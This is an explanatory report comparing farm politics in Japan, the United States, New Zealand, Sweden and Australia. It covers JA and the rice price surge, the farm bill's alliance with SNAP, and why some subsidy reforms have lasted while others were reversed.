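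Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister after that victory, took Japan into talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries that JA had campaigned against. JA's political groups endorsed candidates who agreed in writing to oppose it unless five products, including rice, were protected, as George Mulgan wrote in East Asia Forum (2014). Rice growers got most of what they wanted. Japan kept the rice tariff and offered American and Australian growers small extra quotas that would have reached 78,400 tonnes, about 1 percent of the country's rice consumption. The United States then left the agreement, so only the Australian quota took effect. Beef farmers fared worse, as their tariff was due to fall from 38.5 to 9 percent.

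Abe's 2015 reform of JA ended its central union's power to audit and guide local cooperatives, which had helped the union control them. His government also wanted to limit how much business cooperatives could do with associate members, who use JA's bank and insurance without farming and now make up more than half its membership. This limit would have hurt JA far more than the loss of the union's powers. George Mulgan (2015) reported that the government postponed the decision for five years, leaving the limit as a threat. The government ended its review without setting one.

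She also noted that only about half of voters turned out in local elections, which magnifies the influence of an organised bloc. *Comment on “Political Economy of Agricultural Reform in Japan under Abe's Administration”* reports that her later study of the reform, with the economist Masayoshi Honma, concluded that rural members of the Diet still found it hard to oppose JA. In a close lower-house race, even a small bloc of votes can decide whether they keep their seats.

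### The price surge of 2024–25

A five-kilogram bag of rice cost about 2,000 yen in early 2024 and nearly twice that a year later. Inoue, drawing on a ministry report, attributes the rise to a small gap between supply and demand. The ministry had expected rice consumption to keep falling, but tourists and households bought more, and a very hot summer reduced the amount of table rice obtained from each tonne harvested. Because the policy aimed to limit production to forecast demand, there was little spare rice when the forecast was wrong.

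The economists Yoshihisa Godo and Futoshi Yamauchi argue instead, in *Japan reaps the consequences of flawed rice policies* (2025), that there was no production shortage. They blame panic buying after an earthquake warning, speculation and a rigid market. Both accounts are probably partly right, since people hoard more readily when there is little spare supply. Either way, decades of managing supply had left the market vulnerable to shocks.

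The government began releasing rice from its emergency reserve in March 2025. JA's trading arm bought about 90% of the first lots, and the rice was slow to reach the shops. In May the agriculture minister, Taku Eto, said he never bought rice because his supporters gave him so much. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba replaced him with Shinjiro Koizumi, who sold reserve rice directly to retailers at a low fixed price. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (2025) saw these sales, which bypassed the cooperatives, as a threat to JA's control of distribution.

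Jeyaretnam (2025) wrote in *How Rice Could Decide Japan's Next Election* that the LDP was betting that cheaper rice would win urban votes, at the risk of losing farmers. The bet failed, and in July 2025 the governing coalition lost its majority in the upper house. It had already lost the lower house, so for the first time since 1955 an LDP-led coalition controlled neither. In May, rice had cost twice as much as a year earlier. But Lam and Lim also blame weak wages and a new far-right party that campaigned against migration, so nobody can say how many votes the coalition lost because of rice.

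In August Ishiba announced that Japan would grow more rice. He resigned soon afterwards, and Sanae Takaichi, who succeeded him in October, returned to matching production to demand while prices were still near their record. LDP members who represent farm interests had strongly opposed the increase because it could lower prices, and they backed the new agriculture minister, Norikazu Suzuki, according to Adnkronos' *FOCUS: Japan Reverses Rice Output Boost Policy* (2025).

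The government also kept its restrictions on rice imports, although Koizumi had suggested emergency imports. It could have sold more of the existing import quota as table rice without any trading partner's consent, because Japan itself sets the 100,000-tonne limit on those sales. In autumn 2025, domestic rice sold for about 610 yen a kilogram before milling, so traders could pay the full tariff on foreign rice that cost less than about 270 yen a kilogram and still compete. Some imported small amounts this way.

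### From shortage to glut

Farmers responded to the high price by growing more rice, without any new policy. The 2025 harvest was 7.47 million tonnes, above forecast demand of 6.97 to 7.11 million. In July 2026 the Diet passed a law that makes farmers responsible for matching production to demand. It dropped the provision on production adjustment, which had survived the end of *gentan*. The government may now release reserves when demand jumps as well as when harvests fail, large private companies must hold some reserves too, and food businesses must report their stocks (Japan Today's *Cabinet OKs demand-based rice output policy, boosts shortage measures*). The price surge prompted these last measures, which help shoppers.

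By September 2026 the price wholesalers paid for rice had fallen 42 percent in a year, to 21,293 yen for 60 kilograms, according to *New Rice Prices Plunge 42 Pct in Collector-Wholesaler Transactions* (2026). News On Japan's *Japan's New Rice Prices Plunge 42%* (2026) reports that some supermarkets sold new rice at around 2,000 yen for five kilograms. Growing, milling and selling that amount costs 2,816 yen, according to an official cost index published in April. The wholesale price was still the third highest on record and about 40 percent higher than for the 2023 crop.

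The government stepped in anyway. In September it decided to buy back 210,000 of the 590,000 tonnes it had released from the reserve, to prevent a price collapse (Japan Today, *Japan to buy back 210,000 tons of emergency rice to prevent price collapse*). In October the ministry planned to buy another 100,000 tonnes, citing food security, because the reserve was far below its target of a million tonnes (*Japan Govt to Buy Back More Rice to Replenish Stockpiles* (2026)). Both reasons are real, and both favour buying when prices are falling, but a government that cared only about the reserve would not mind if prices fell further before it bought.

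In December the government also decided to store reserve rice for three years instead of five, according to *Japan to Shorten Stockpiled Rice Storage Period to 3 Years* (2026). To keep a million tonnes in store, it would have to buy about 333,000 tonnes a year instead of 200,000. It has usually sold old reserve rice as animal feed, so the change could take another 133,000 tonnes of table rice off the market a year, nearly 2 percent of the harvest.

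The price surge therefore gave shoppers influence for about five months, from Eto's dismissal to Ishiba's departure. They got cheap reserve rice and a promise of larger harvests, but the promise lapsed when Ishiba left office. The tariff, the import quota and the payments for growing other crops all stayed in place. The LDP's farm members were still there when the leadership changed, and shoppers had no organisation to keep up the pressure.

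No large party has since sought votes by siding with shoppers against farmers. On 26 November 2026 the opposition Constitutional Democrats asked the agriculture minister, Arata Takebe, to buy back more rice quickly and secure enough money for the new paddy policy that starts in 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *立憲、水田政策で武部農水相に5項目要請 備蓄米の追加買い戻しや予算確保* (2026). Takebe replied that the policy's success depended on getting the budget, and asked for their help.

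## The US farm bill and its alliance with food assistance

Japanese farmers could rely on one party for most of seventy years, but American farmers have usually needed votes from both parties. Since the 1960s, many of those votes have come from members of Congress whose districts have hardly any farms. Those members wanted to help poor families buy food, and in 1973 Congress put food assistance and farm support in the same bill.

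### A law that keeps expiring

A farm bill is a package of laws on farming, food and rural affairs that Congress rewrites about every five years. The first, in 1933, paid farmers to plant less to raise crop prices, and the 1938 act added crop insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026) lists twelve parts, or titles, in recent bills, including crop support, conservation, farm loans, research and forestry, and estimates their cost at $1.374 trillion over ten years. Most of this goes to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, which helps poor households buy food. When Congress passed the 2018 bill, nutrition accounted for $664 billion of a ten-year total of $867 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

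Expiry burdens the farm bill's defenders less than it usually would, because farm acts from the 1930s and 1940s never expire and each new bill only suspends them. If a farm bill lapses, the old acts take effect again, starting with dairy, and the government would have to support some farm prices at a share of "parity", the price that would give farmers the buying power they had just before the First World War. At the end of 2012, officials warned that this could double the price of milk, and Congress extended the farm bill within days.

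The next such date is 1 January 2027. The Arkansas Farm Bureau's *U.S. House Passes Farm Bill* (2026) explains that the Farm Bureau wants Congress to keep suspending the old law rather than repeal it, because the threat of its return forces legislators to revisit farm programmes. Members of Congress who oppose all farm support therefore can't end it by doing nothing.

### Trading votes

In the 1950s, members of Congress from farm areas fought each other. Southern Democrats wanted high fixed support prices for cotton, while Midwestern corn growers objected to the planting limits that came with them. The conflict ended with the House defeating a farm bill for the first time, in 1962 (Coppess 2024, *History and the 2024 House Farm Bill*). A year later, wheat farmers rejected the new wheat policy in a referendum.

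By then farm members needed votes from city members, who needed their help with food stamps because Southerners on the House Agriculture Committee had repeatedly blocked them. Trading votes on different subjects is called logrolling. Suppose that in a chamber of 100, 25 members support only farm payments, 35 support only food aid, and 40 oppose both. Farm payments lose 25 to 75 and food aid loses 35 to 65, but a bill combining them passes 60 to 40.

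On 8 April 1964 the House passed the food stamp bill by 229 votes to 189 and a bill to rescue cotton and wheat support by 211 to 203. The cotton and wheat bill would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it.

Trading votes across separate bills is risky because one bill can pass while the other fails. In 1965, rural members supplied the margin in the House for repealing a clause of the Taft-Hartley Act, a labour law, in return for city members' votes on the farm bill, according to Resources' *Some Highlights of 1965 Agriculture*. The clause lets states ban contracts that make union membership a condition of a job. The farm bill became law, but opponents in the Senate blocked the repeal with a filibuster, so the city members got nothing lasting for their votes. Putting both halves of a trade in one bill removes this risk, and Congress did that in 1973 when it added food stamps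 to the farm bill.

The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bills* (2026) records the House votes since then. These are some of them:

| Bill | First House vote | Final House vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 226–182 | 252–151 |
| 1981 | 192–160 | 205–203 |
| 1990 | 327–91 | 318–102 |
| 1996 | 270–155 | 318–89 |
| 2002 | 291–120 | 280–141 |
| 2008 | 231–191 | 318–106 |
| 2014 | 195–234 (failed) | 251–166 |
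| 2018 | 198–213 (failed) | 369–47 |
| 2025 budget law | 215–214 | 218–214 |
| 2026 | 224–200 | Not yet held |

The alliance was not always comfortable, as the 1981 bill's two-vote margin shows. But in 2008 it was strong enough to override two vetoes by President George W. Bush. There were two because a clerical error had left the trade title out of the first version of the bill.

### Freedom to Farm

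The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 tried to phase out farm support. Their plan, "Freedom to Farm", failed in the House Agriculture Committee that September. Party leaders then put a version into a large budget bill, which President Clinton vetoed for reasons that had little to do with farming. The plan became law in April 1996.

The act ended payments that rose when grain and cotton prices fell, and it lifted most limits on planting. Growers instead got seven years of fixed payments, which totaled about $36 billion and were smaller towards the end. They could plant nearly anything and still receive the money.

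High grain prices made the new programme easy to accept. The old programme had topped up the price of corn to $2.75 a bushel, and in the winter of 1995–96 corn sold for more than $3, so it would have paid nothing. The new one paid about 25 cents a bushel in 1996 whatever the price.

Prices then fell, and corn from the 1998 harvest sold for about $1.94 a bushel. At that price the old programme would have paid growers about 81 cents a bushel, while the fixed payment was only 38 cents. Congress added an emergency payment worth half the fixed payment, which brought the total to 57 cents. In 1999 it doubled the fixed payment, for a total of about 73 cents. Within three years of the reform, growers were getting nearly what the old programme would have paid them. They also had a separate price guarantee through government crop loans, which the act had kept. Emergency payments for low prices came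 to about $18 billion between 1998 and 2001. All direct government payments to farmers rose from about $7 billion in 1996 to $23 billion in 2000.

The 2002 farm bill brought back payments that rise when crop prices fall and kept the fixed payments. For urban members of Congress, it restored food stamps to many legal immigrants who had lost them in 1996. The fixed payments, which were meant to end farmers' dependence on government support, lasted until 2014, more than a decade past their deadline.

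Nothing bound later Congresses to the plan, which is the problem Munger describes. Congress had also left the old parity law in place, so it had to pass a new farm bill in 2002 anyway. One lasting effect of the reform was that the government never went back to paying grain farmers to idle land as a condition of yearly price support.

### The alliance breaks

In June 2013 a farm bill failed on the House floor for the first time since Congress added food stamps to it. The bill would have cut SNAP by about $20 billion over ten years, which was too much for most Democrats and too little for many conservative Republicans. Republican leaders then split it in two. The farm half passed 216 to 208 and the nutrition half, with a cut of about $39 billion, passed 217 to 210, both on party lines. The House recombined them for talks with the Senate, and the final law cut SNAP by about $8 billion.

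The farm half's passage in the House suggests that farm programmes could survive there without food stamps, though only just. But the Senate never voted on farm programmes alone, and its Democratic majority had no reason to accept them without food stamps.

In 2018 the House initially rejected the farm bill, partly because conservatives wanted to vote on immigration first. The same bill, which included stricter work rules for SNAP recipients, passed a month later by 213 to 211 with no Democratic votes. After negotiators dropped most of the new rules, the final version got 369 votes. The 156 extra votes are probably the clearest evidence in the table that city members' support for farm programmes depends on what happens to SNAP.

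The two sides of the alliance are very unequal. Coppess notes that fewer than 500,000 farms received government payments in 2022, while more than 40 million people a month used SNAP. In early 2024 the official ten-year spending forecast was $1.15 trillion for SNAP and $285 billion for farm payments, conservation and crop insurance. That is very roughly $2,900 a year for each person on SNAP and $57,000 for each farm that received payments.

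Coppess blames budget rules for the conflict. If a bill cannot cost more than the forecast, a member of Congress who wants higher crop payments has to find the money elsewhere in the bill, and SNAP is by far the largest item. In KMUW's *A Farm Bill needs rural and urban support* (2026), he calls making one group take from another "political dynamite". Mike Stranz of the National Farmers Union says in the same piece that recent farm bills have been about "subtraction rather than addition".

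Congress made its largest cut to SNAP in July 2025, in a budget law that also cut taxes. It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Senate passed the law 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cut SNAP by about $187 billion over ten years, more than twenty times the 2014 cut, and raise farm spending by about $66 billion. The corn price below which the main farm programme starts paying rose from $3.70 to $4.10 a bushel.

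The law also makes states pay part of SNAP benefits from October 2027. A state's share depends on its payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* gives Virginia's preliminary rate for 2026 as 8.64 percent, which would make the state pay 10 percent of benefits. Cato, which favours smaller government, wants Congress to keep the deadline. States with very high error rates can get a delay of up to two years, so a state just below that threshold might benefit from a higher error rate.

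### The bill still waiting in December 2026

Reconciliation allows only provisions that change mandatory spending, money spent without a yearly vote. Farm research, rural development and farm loans therefore had to wait for another bill. In Era-Enterprise's *Farm Bill 2.0 One Step Closer to Becoming Law*, John Boozman, the Republican chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee, calls the budget law "Farm Bill 1.0".

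The House passed its version of the second bill on 30 April 2026. That version would add only $162 million to mandatory spending over six years, because the big increases were already law. The Senate committee rejected its own version on 6 August in a party-line dispute over the states' share of SNAP costs, as Roll Call's *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (2026) reports. The committee approved the bill 12 to 11 on 16 September, two weeks before the last extension of the 2018 law ran out.

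Boozman has offered to delay the states' payments by a year, and the committee's senior Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, wants a delay of at least two. Farmers also disagree about California's ban on pork from closely confined pigs. The House bill would stop the state from enforcing the ban against farmers elsewhere, and the Senate bill wouldn't. Many pork producers want the ban gone, but IBTimes UK's *I Could Lose My Market* (2026) quotes a Missouri hog farmer, Joe Maxwell, who earns about 5 percent more on pigs he sells in California.

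Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, so Republicans have a few weeks left to pass their own farm bill. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the farm bill could be part of a package with the annual defence bill and government funding, which runs out on 11 December (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Congress had not passed the farm bill as of 4 December.

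The trade of farm programmes for SNAP money has mostly stopped working, although members still agree on most farm questions. Jordan Dux of the Nebraska Farm Bureau denies that the alliance has fractured, noting that some Democrats voted for the House bill and that the Senate committee unanimously adopted a package of amendments. But the main crop programmes now run through the 2031 harvest, so city members can't threaten to block them to secure SNAP money. They can only hold up research and rural programmes, which matter less to most farm groups. City members may gain leverage in January, when Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote and could make any new farm money depend on undoing the SNAP cuts.

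### Payments outside the farm bill

Since 2018 farmers have also received very large sums that no farm bill provided for:

| Period | Reason given | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Foreign tariffs in retaliation for American ones | About $23 billion paid, of $28 billion announced |
| 2020–21 | Pandemic | About $31 billion |
| December 2024 law | Low crop prices, and disasters in 2023 and 2024 | $31 billion |
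| December 2025 | Trade disruption and high costs | $12 billion announced |
| 2026 | High diesel prices | $8 billion announced |

These total about $105 billion, consistent with Stranz's estimate that temporary aid has cost more than $100 billion over about ten years. His union wants a better permanent programme instead.

The trade aid of 2018–19 and 2025 didn't need a new vote in Congress because it came through the Commodity Credit Corporation, a government body created in 1933. The corporation can borrow up to $30 billion from the Treasury to support farm prices and incomes. An agriculture secretary can use it within weeks, and one did so a few months before the 2018 midterm elections. Farm programmes from the 1930s therefore help today's farmers even when Congress is deadlocked, as the lock-in argument predicts. The House's 2026 bill would also create standing authority for one-off disaster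 payments.

This way of paying farmers does not require a bargain with urban legislators, but it depends on a friendly president or a majority in Congress willing to add farm money to another urgent bill.

### Why members vote for farm support

Final votes on a farm bill are a poor guide to why members support farmers. A member from Chicago may vote yes to support SNAP, and one from Kansas may vote no because they think SNAP costs too much. Researchers therefore prefer votes on single amendments, or scores that combine many votes. Thomas Stratmann's *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting* (1992) used amendments to the 1985 farm bill and found that members whose districts grew one protected crop backed programmes for other crops more often than their districts' interests would explain. So vote trading also takes place among supporters of different crops.

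Bellemare and Carnes found that electoral incentives mattered more than lobbying or legislators' own preferences in explaining why members of Congress support agricultural protection. They measured support by the scores the American Farm Bureau gave members for their votes.

This study has limits. Districts with many farmers are also more likely to elect a farmer and to attract farm money, so the three influences are hard to separate. The Farm Bureau chooses which votes it scores, and it takes positions on taxes and environmental rules as well as farm subsidies, so a conservative member might score well without caring about wheat prices. The study also explains differences between members, not why Congress as a whole protects farmers. If lobbying had moved every member equally, the comparison would not show it.

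Still, the result fits the failed votes of 2013 and 2018. Members from farm districts kept backing farm programmes, and those who changed their votes mostly represented districts with few farmers.

### Is the farm lobby losing its voice?

In 2018 the consultancy Stratfor, now RANE, argued that farmers' political weight would slowly fade. It cited fewer and larger farms, a farm share of GDP below 1 percent, and a decline since 2008 in agribusiness's share of all lobbying money. SNAP took up 80 percent of the 2014 farm bill and most of the debate over it in Congress. Farm groups could not get the visa system for seasonal workers updated or stop a trade war that hurt their exports. Stratfor expected long-term aid to become harder to get.

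That last prediction was wrong. The government followed the $12 billion it had just announced with another $16 billion a year later and far more after that. Congress then raised the support prices in 2025. RANE had also treated SNAP's growing share of the bill as a sign of farmers' weakness, but that share grows whenever more people need food aid, even if farmers lose nothing.

RANE's other evidence has held up better. Farm groups opposed the 2018 tariffs but couldn't prevent them, and soybean growers again lost sales to China because of a second round in 2025. American farmers have more power to win transfers than RANE expected, but they have lost the past decade's largest fights over policies that affect their markets and received payments afterwards.

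RANE also noticed that agribusiness was giving a larger share of its political donations to Republicans. This helped farmers in 2025, when Congress raised farm support on Republican votes alone, but it leaves them with fewer allies among Democrats, who take control of Congress in January.

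## New Zealand in 1984 and other attempts to end farm support

New Zealand ended nearly all its farm support in the mid-1980s, and no government has restored it since. Australia did much the same for milk in 2000, and that reform is still in place. Sweden tried a similar reform in 1990, but it lasted less than four years. In the United States, farmers got most of their old support back within three years of the 1996 reform.

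### A short period of high support

For most of the twentieth century New Zealand gave its farmers little help. That changed after Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973 and partly closed its market to New Zealand's butter and lamb. Britain had taken 31 percent of the country's exports the year before. Oil prices also rose, and Robert Muldoon's government tried to close the trade deficit by paying farmers to produce more. These were the main schemes that Gouin (2006) describes in *Agricultural Sector Adjustment Following Removal of Government Subsidies in New Zealand*, with amounts in New Zealand dollars:

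- Supplementary Minimum Prices, from 1978, topped up farmers' income when the market price fell below a target.
- Livestock loans, from 1976, paid $12 for each extra sheep or its equivalent. If the farmer kept the larger flock for two years, the government wrote the loan off.
- Land loans, from 1978, paid up to $250 a hectare for turning rough land into pasture. Successful farmers repaid only half.
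- The boards that marketed meat, wool and dairy products could borrow from the central bank at 1 percent interest. Farmers got cheap loans from the state's Rural Bank and cheap fertiliser.

The minimum prices cost little until 1981, an election year, when the government set them above market prices. Support then doubled within three or four years and reached 30 to 34 percent of the value of farm output by mid-1984, according to the economist Ron Sandrey. Sheep farmers received most of it. Two million hectares of poor land were farmed only because of the subsidies, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Removal of agricultural and fisheries subsidies*, and in 1983 about 6,000 tons of unsold sheep meat became fertiliser.

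### Why it ended

Muldoon called an early election for July 1984. Investors expected a devaluation and sold New Zealand dollars until the central bank suspended currency trading. Labour won, and the currency fell by 20 percent within days. The budget deficit was about 9 percent of GDP, and farm subsidies soon equalled nearly 40 percent of the deficit.

New Zealand could not afford to support its farmers as Japan or the European Community did. Farming made up more than 10 percent of its GDP in the 1970s, compared with less than 4 percent in most rich countries, so supporting farmers at the same rate cost the rest of the economy about three times as much. Farmers also exported most of what they produced, so the government couldn't pass the cost on to shoppers through high food prices. It had to pay in cash, which made the support easy to see and cut. The loss of that support fits the low-cost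 argument well, because farming was too large a part of the economy to subsidise cheaply.

Labour also depended little on farmers' votes. It won 56 of the 95 seats in 1984, mostly in towns and cities. New Zealand's parliament has had a single chamber since 1950, and the country has no president, so a party with a majority could end a programme without anyone else's agreement. Sandrey (1991) thought the public was tired of government intervention and that this made it easier for a left-wing party to adopt free-market policies.

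The main farm organisation, Federated Farmers, was divided. Its leaders supported the wider reform because they wanted lower inflation and because import controls and tariffs had made what farmers bought more expensive, which the subsidies only partly offset. But the government ended farm support within about a year and cut industrial tariffs over the following decade, so farmers lost their subsidies before they got the full benefit of lower tariffs. Thousands marched on Parliament in 1986, but the government did not change course.

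### What happened to the farms

In 1985–86 farmers' returns on a lamb fell by about $12, or half, according to *A sunset industry?* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopaedia. It also reports that the value of grazing farms fell by 32 percent between 1982 and 1988. *What can the UK learn from New Zealand?* (2017), a blog post on a British review of the reform, says that land prices fell by more than half. Inflation may explain the difference, because consumer prices rose by about a third between 1982 and 1985 alone. Adjusted for inflation, the fall reported in Te Ara is also more than half. But Te Ara's figure starts in 1982, two years before the reform, so some of the fall may have other causes.

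In 1986 the Rural Bank estimated that 8,000 to 9,000 farmers were in serious financial difficulty, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Rude awakening*. About 8,100 farmers, a tenth of the total, applied to have part of their debt written off. The bank accepted 4,700 of them and cancelled $228 million, about a third of what they owed. In return it raised the interest on their remaining debt to the market rate.

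The government spent much more on the marketing boards. It let the Dairy Board settle about $750 million of debt for $150 million and spent $930 million on the Meat Board's losses. The agriculture ministry's spending therefore peaked in 1987, at more than $1.7 billion, two years after the reform began. People who describe the reform as an overnight end to support leave out this spending, although most of it paid for past subsidies.

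Prime Minister David Lange suggested that 5,000 farmers, about 7 percent, would have to leave the land. Federated Farmers later estimated that 800 had to leave. Nobody kept an official count, and lenders pressed many others to sell, so the true number is probably higher. Around 350 families took a $45,000 grant to leave. The number of farms rose until 1989, partly because, according to Gouin, families were willing to accept a lower standard of living before giving up farming.

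Sheep numbers fell by 43 percent between 1982 and 2002, to about 40 million, and were below 25 million by 2023. Dairy farming and forestry took over much of the land, and wool prices were poor, so the reform caused only part of the decline. Gouin concludes that farming kept up its economic activity despite losing the subsidies. Between 1990 and 2010 the flock shrank by more than 40 percent, but lamb production fell far less because ewes had more lambs and farmers raised them to heavier weights. Some of that gain in productivity came from giving up the worst land.

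Support has stayed very low. It averaged 0.7 percent of farm receipts in 2018–20, according to the OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2021*, and was still below 1 percent in 2021–23. Most of the remaining support comes from health rules that keep out foreign poultry and eggs.

### Subsidies, interest rates and the dollar

Farmers lost their subsidies just as the government freed interest rates and let the currency float, so ending the subsidies caused only part of the fall in their incomes. The New Zealand dollar floated in March 1985 and by October had regained two thirds of what it lost in the devaluation. A shipment that sold abroad for the equivalent of NZ$100 before the devaluation would have brought in NZ$125 right after it and NZ$107 by October. The currency's rise alone would have cut receipts by 14 percent. World prices for farm products were also weak.

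Higher interest rates mattered most to farmers in debt. The farmers who got debt relief had owed about $150,000 each on average, so a rise of 10 percentage points would have added $15,000 a year to the average farmer's interest payments. A farm selling 1,500 lambs at $12 less per head lost a similar amount, $18,000, whether or not it had debt. Part of the interest increase came from the loss of a subsidy, since the Rural Bank had been lending below the market rate.

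Many farmers had borrowed because land prices were rising. Land values went up about two and a half times between 1975–76 and 1982–83, according to *Top economist objects to the cost of restructuring*, a newspaper report from April 1986. In 1983–84, new mortgage borrowing supplied 30 percent of the cash available on sheep and beef farms. Farms that depended on borrowing against their land would have been in trouble once land prices stopped rising, even if the subsidies had continued.

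No study can separate these causes exactly, because they affected every farm at once. The evidence suggests that a country with stable interest rates and a stable currency could end farm subsidies with less hardship than New Zealand did. But a government without a financial crisis has less reason to end them.

### Did farmers lose power or only subsidies?

Farmers once held far more political offices than their numbers would suggest. From the 1920s to the 1960s about half of New Zealand's ministers were farmers, according to The Conversation. Gouin shows that only the boards serving the home market lost their powers in the 1980s, although The Conversation lists the end of the producer boards in that decade among the causes of farmers' decline. The Dairy Board kept its export monopoly until 2001, when a special law let it merge with the two largest dairy companies into Fonterra, a cooperative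 that 95 percent of dairy farmers belonged to. The government also created an export monopoly for kiwifruit in 1988, during deregulation. Farmers therefore kept the right to sell abroad as a group, which cost taxpayers nothing.

Farmers' share of seats in New Zealand's Parliament depends on who counts as a farmer. RNZ's *Older and more farmers* (2023) reports a Parliamentary Library count in which 10 of the 122 members elected in 2023, or 8 percent, had been farmers. About 5.85 percent of workers were in farming. 1News' *New MP intake heavy on farmers, light on unionists* (2023) counted 18 members with a farming background, or 15 percent. Another RNZ count found 12 members with farm-related jobs and 18 more with farming backgrounds, together about a quarter of Parliament.

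The share of members who have been farmers also changes with the party in power. In the Parliament elected in 2020, when Labour won a large majority, only 3 percent of members had been farmers, about half of farming's share of workers. In 2018, nine of the 11 members with farm experience belonged to the National Party, the main party of the right, according to Newshub's *Rural experience lacking in Parliament, research shows* (2018). Farmers are therefore overrepresented mostly among National and its allies, and a single election can end their overrepresentation in Parliament.

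The fight over emissions is better evidence of farmers' power. Farming produces about half of New Zealand's greenhouse gases, but farmers don't pay for them under the emissions trading scheme that covers most other industries. A partnership of government, farm groups and Māori landowners, He Waka Eke Noa, tried to agree on a price. In 2021 a new movement, Groundswell, brought tractors into towns across the country to protest against environmental rules. Its supporters helped unseat the chair of the sheep and beef farmers' organisation, who had taken part in the talks. The president of Federated Farmers, Andrew Hoggard, left to stand for ACT, a small party to the right of National that campaigned against the pricing plans. National then backed away from cooperating with Labour, and the partnership collapsed in 2023.

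The Conversation's article, written before that year's election, warned that the split could turn farmers into just another noisy lobby. Instead, farmers gained influence, at least at first. National formed a coalition with ACT and New Zealand First, and Hoggard and another former Federated Farmers official became ministers. The coalition took farming out of the emissions trading law in 2024. In October 2025 it ruled out a price on farm methane and lowered the target for cutting methane by 2050 from 24–47 percent to 14–24 percent. Under New Zealand's proportional voting system, used since 1996, parties on the right compete for farmers' votes, which may have given a divided farm lobby more leverage than a united one loyal to National.

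This exemption does not appear in the OECD's figures. Farm emissions are roughly 40 million tonnes a year, so charging $50 a tonne for all of them would cost farmers $2 billion. Earlier plans would have charged them for only 5 percent, or $100 million. The support the OECD does measure, 0.7 percent of farm receipts, is about $200 million. The exemption is therefore worth between half and ten times that amount, depending on what farmers would otherwise have paid.

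Farmers have not used this influence to get their subsidies back. Kebbell's *What the parties are now offering rural voters* (October 2026) describes three years in which the coalition "raced to give the rural sector anything it asked for". The farm lobby mainly asked for fewer rules. Yet the same government closed a farm innovation fund to new applicants and replaced it with a scheme that relies more on private money, saving $40 million over five years, according to the OECD's *Restoring Public Finances*. New Zealand's farmers lost their subsidies and some of their influence over government, but they can still block a policy that would cost them money.

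### Sweden's reform and the European Union

In Sweden, representatives of farmers and consumers negotiated farm prices, and the country subsidized exports of its surplus grain. In June 1990 parliament voted by a large majority to end price guarantees and export subsidies over five years. It kept tariffs pending the outcome of world trade talks. Farmers got temporary payments per hectare and grants for moving land out of food production.

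The reform took effect on 1 July 1991, the same day Sweden applied to join the European Community for reasons that had little to do with farming. When Sweden became a member in January 1995, its farmers came under the Common Agricultural Policy, which provided guaranteed prices, export refunds and hectare payments. Swedish taxpayers had therefore compensated farmers for losing a kind of support that the farmers soon got back.

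Joining the European Union moved the decision on farm support from Sweden's parliament, which had voted to end it, to a council of ministers in which Sweden was one of 15 members. Farmers therefore did not need to defeat the reform at home. Swedish governments have since been among the strongest critics of the common agricultural policy, but they can't leave it without leaving the Union.

### Australia's milk levy

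Until 2000, Australian states set a high farm price for drinking milk, and a national scheme raised the return on milk used for cheese and butter. Victoria produced more than half of the country's milk and exported much of it as dairy products. Its farmers sold a smaller share as drinking milk than farmers in New South Wales or Queensland, so they gained less from the high price. In a vote at the end of 1999, nearly nine in ten Victorian dairy farmers who took part backed deregulation. The constitution guarantees free trade between states, so once Victoria ended its controls, cheap Victorian milk would have undercut the fixed prices in other states.

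Dairy leaders asked the federal government for compensation, and it agreed on condition that every state ended its controls. Farmers received about 46 cents for each litre of drinking milk they had delivered in 1998–99 and about 9 cents for each litre of other milk, spread over eight years. A farm that had sold 200,000 litres of drinking milk and 300,000 litres of other milk got about A$119,000, or about A$15,000 a year. Shoppers paid most of the roughly A$1.7 billion cost through a levy of 11 cents a litre on drinking milk, which ended in 2009.

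The number of dairy farms in Australia fell from nearly 13,000 in 2000 to about 7,500 in 2010. Deregulation was only one cause, since farms had been closing for decades and a long drought hit the industry in the 2000s. Some politicians have since called for a minimum price, but governments have not brought one back. Since 2020 a federal code has required processors to publish the minimum prices they will pay, which they set themselves.

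### Why some reforms last

Farmers who export have a reason to accept open markets. New Zealand's sheep and dairy farmers and Victoria's dairy farmers could sell at the world price. They also wanted other countries to lower their barriers, which a country can demand more easily if it doesn't subsidize its own farmers. Swedish farmers had short growing seasons and high costs, and joining the European Union offered them higher support. By the same reasoning, Japanese and Norwegian farmers would have even more to lose from reform than Swedish ones.

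For a reform to last, the old programmes also have to be ended permanently. New Zealand abolished its schemes and sold the Rural Bank, whereas Congress left the 1938 and 1949 farm laws in place when it passed its 1996 reform. New Zealand's reform also passed its hardest test early, when farm prices fell in 1985. The ministers who had cut the subsidies were still in office, and voters re-elected them in 1987. The National Party kept the reform when it returned to power in 1990.

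All three reforms included compensation, so it can't explain why only Sweden's failed. The fall in land prices when subsidies end doesn't explain why reform lasts either, because landowners would gain as much from a new subsidy as they did from the old one. The budget is a more likely reason in New Zealand, where restoring the old level of support would still be expensive. Farming is about 7 percent of GDP there and food makes up close to two thirds of exports, according to AHDB's *New Zealand agricultural policy*, a summary from a British farm levy board.

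New Zealand's most generous schemes were also less than ten years old when they ended. Gouin argues that the high support, rather than its removal, was the exception in the country's history. Officials, banks and landowners had had little time to base their plans on it. If the lock-in argument is right, European or Japanese support, which is several decades older, should be harder to end, and New Zealand's success is only weak evidence against this.

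England is now trying a slower method, under a law that sets the yearly cuts to the old income payments in advance. The government is moving the money to environmental schemes and grants, so support continues, but with conditions. According to FarmingUK, the OECD's latest figures show support in the United Kingdom 4.4 percentage points below the European Union's.

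## Protests that made governments retreat

Some governments have given way to protesting farmers. The biggest retreat of recent years was in India, where almost half of all workers still farm. New Zealand's government, however, kept cutting farm support after thousands of farmers marched on Parliament.

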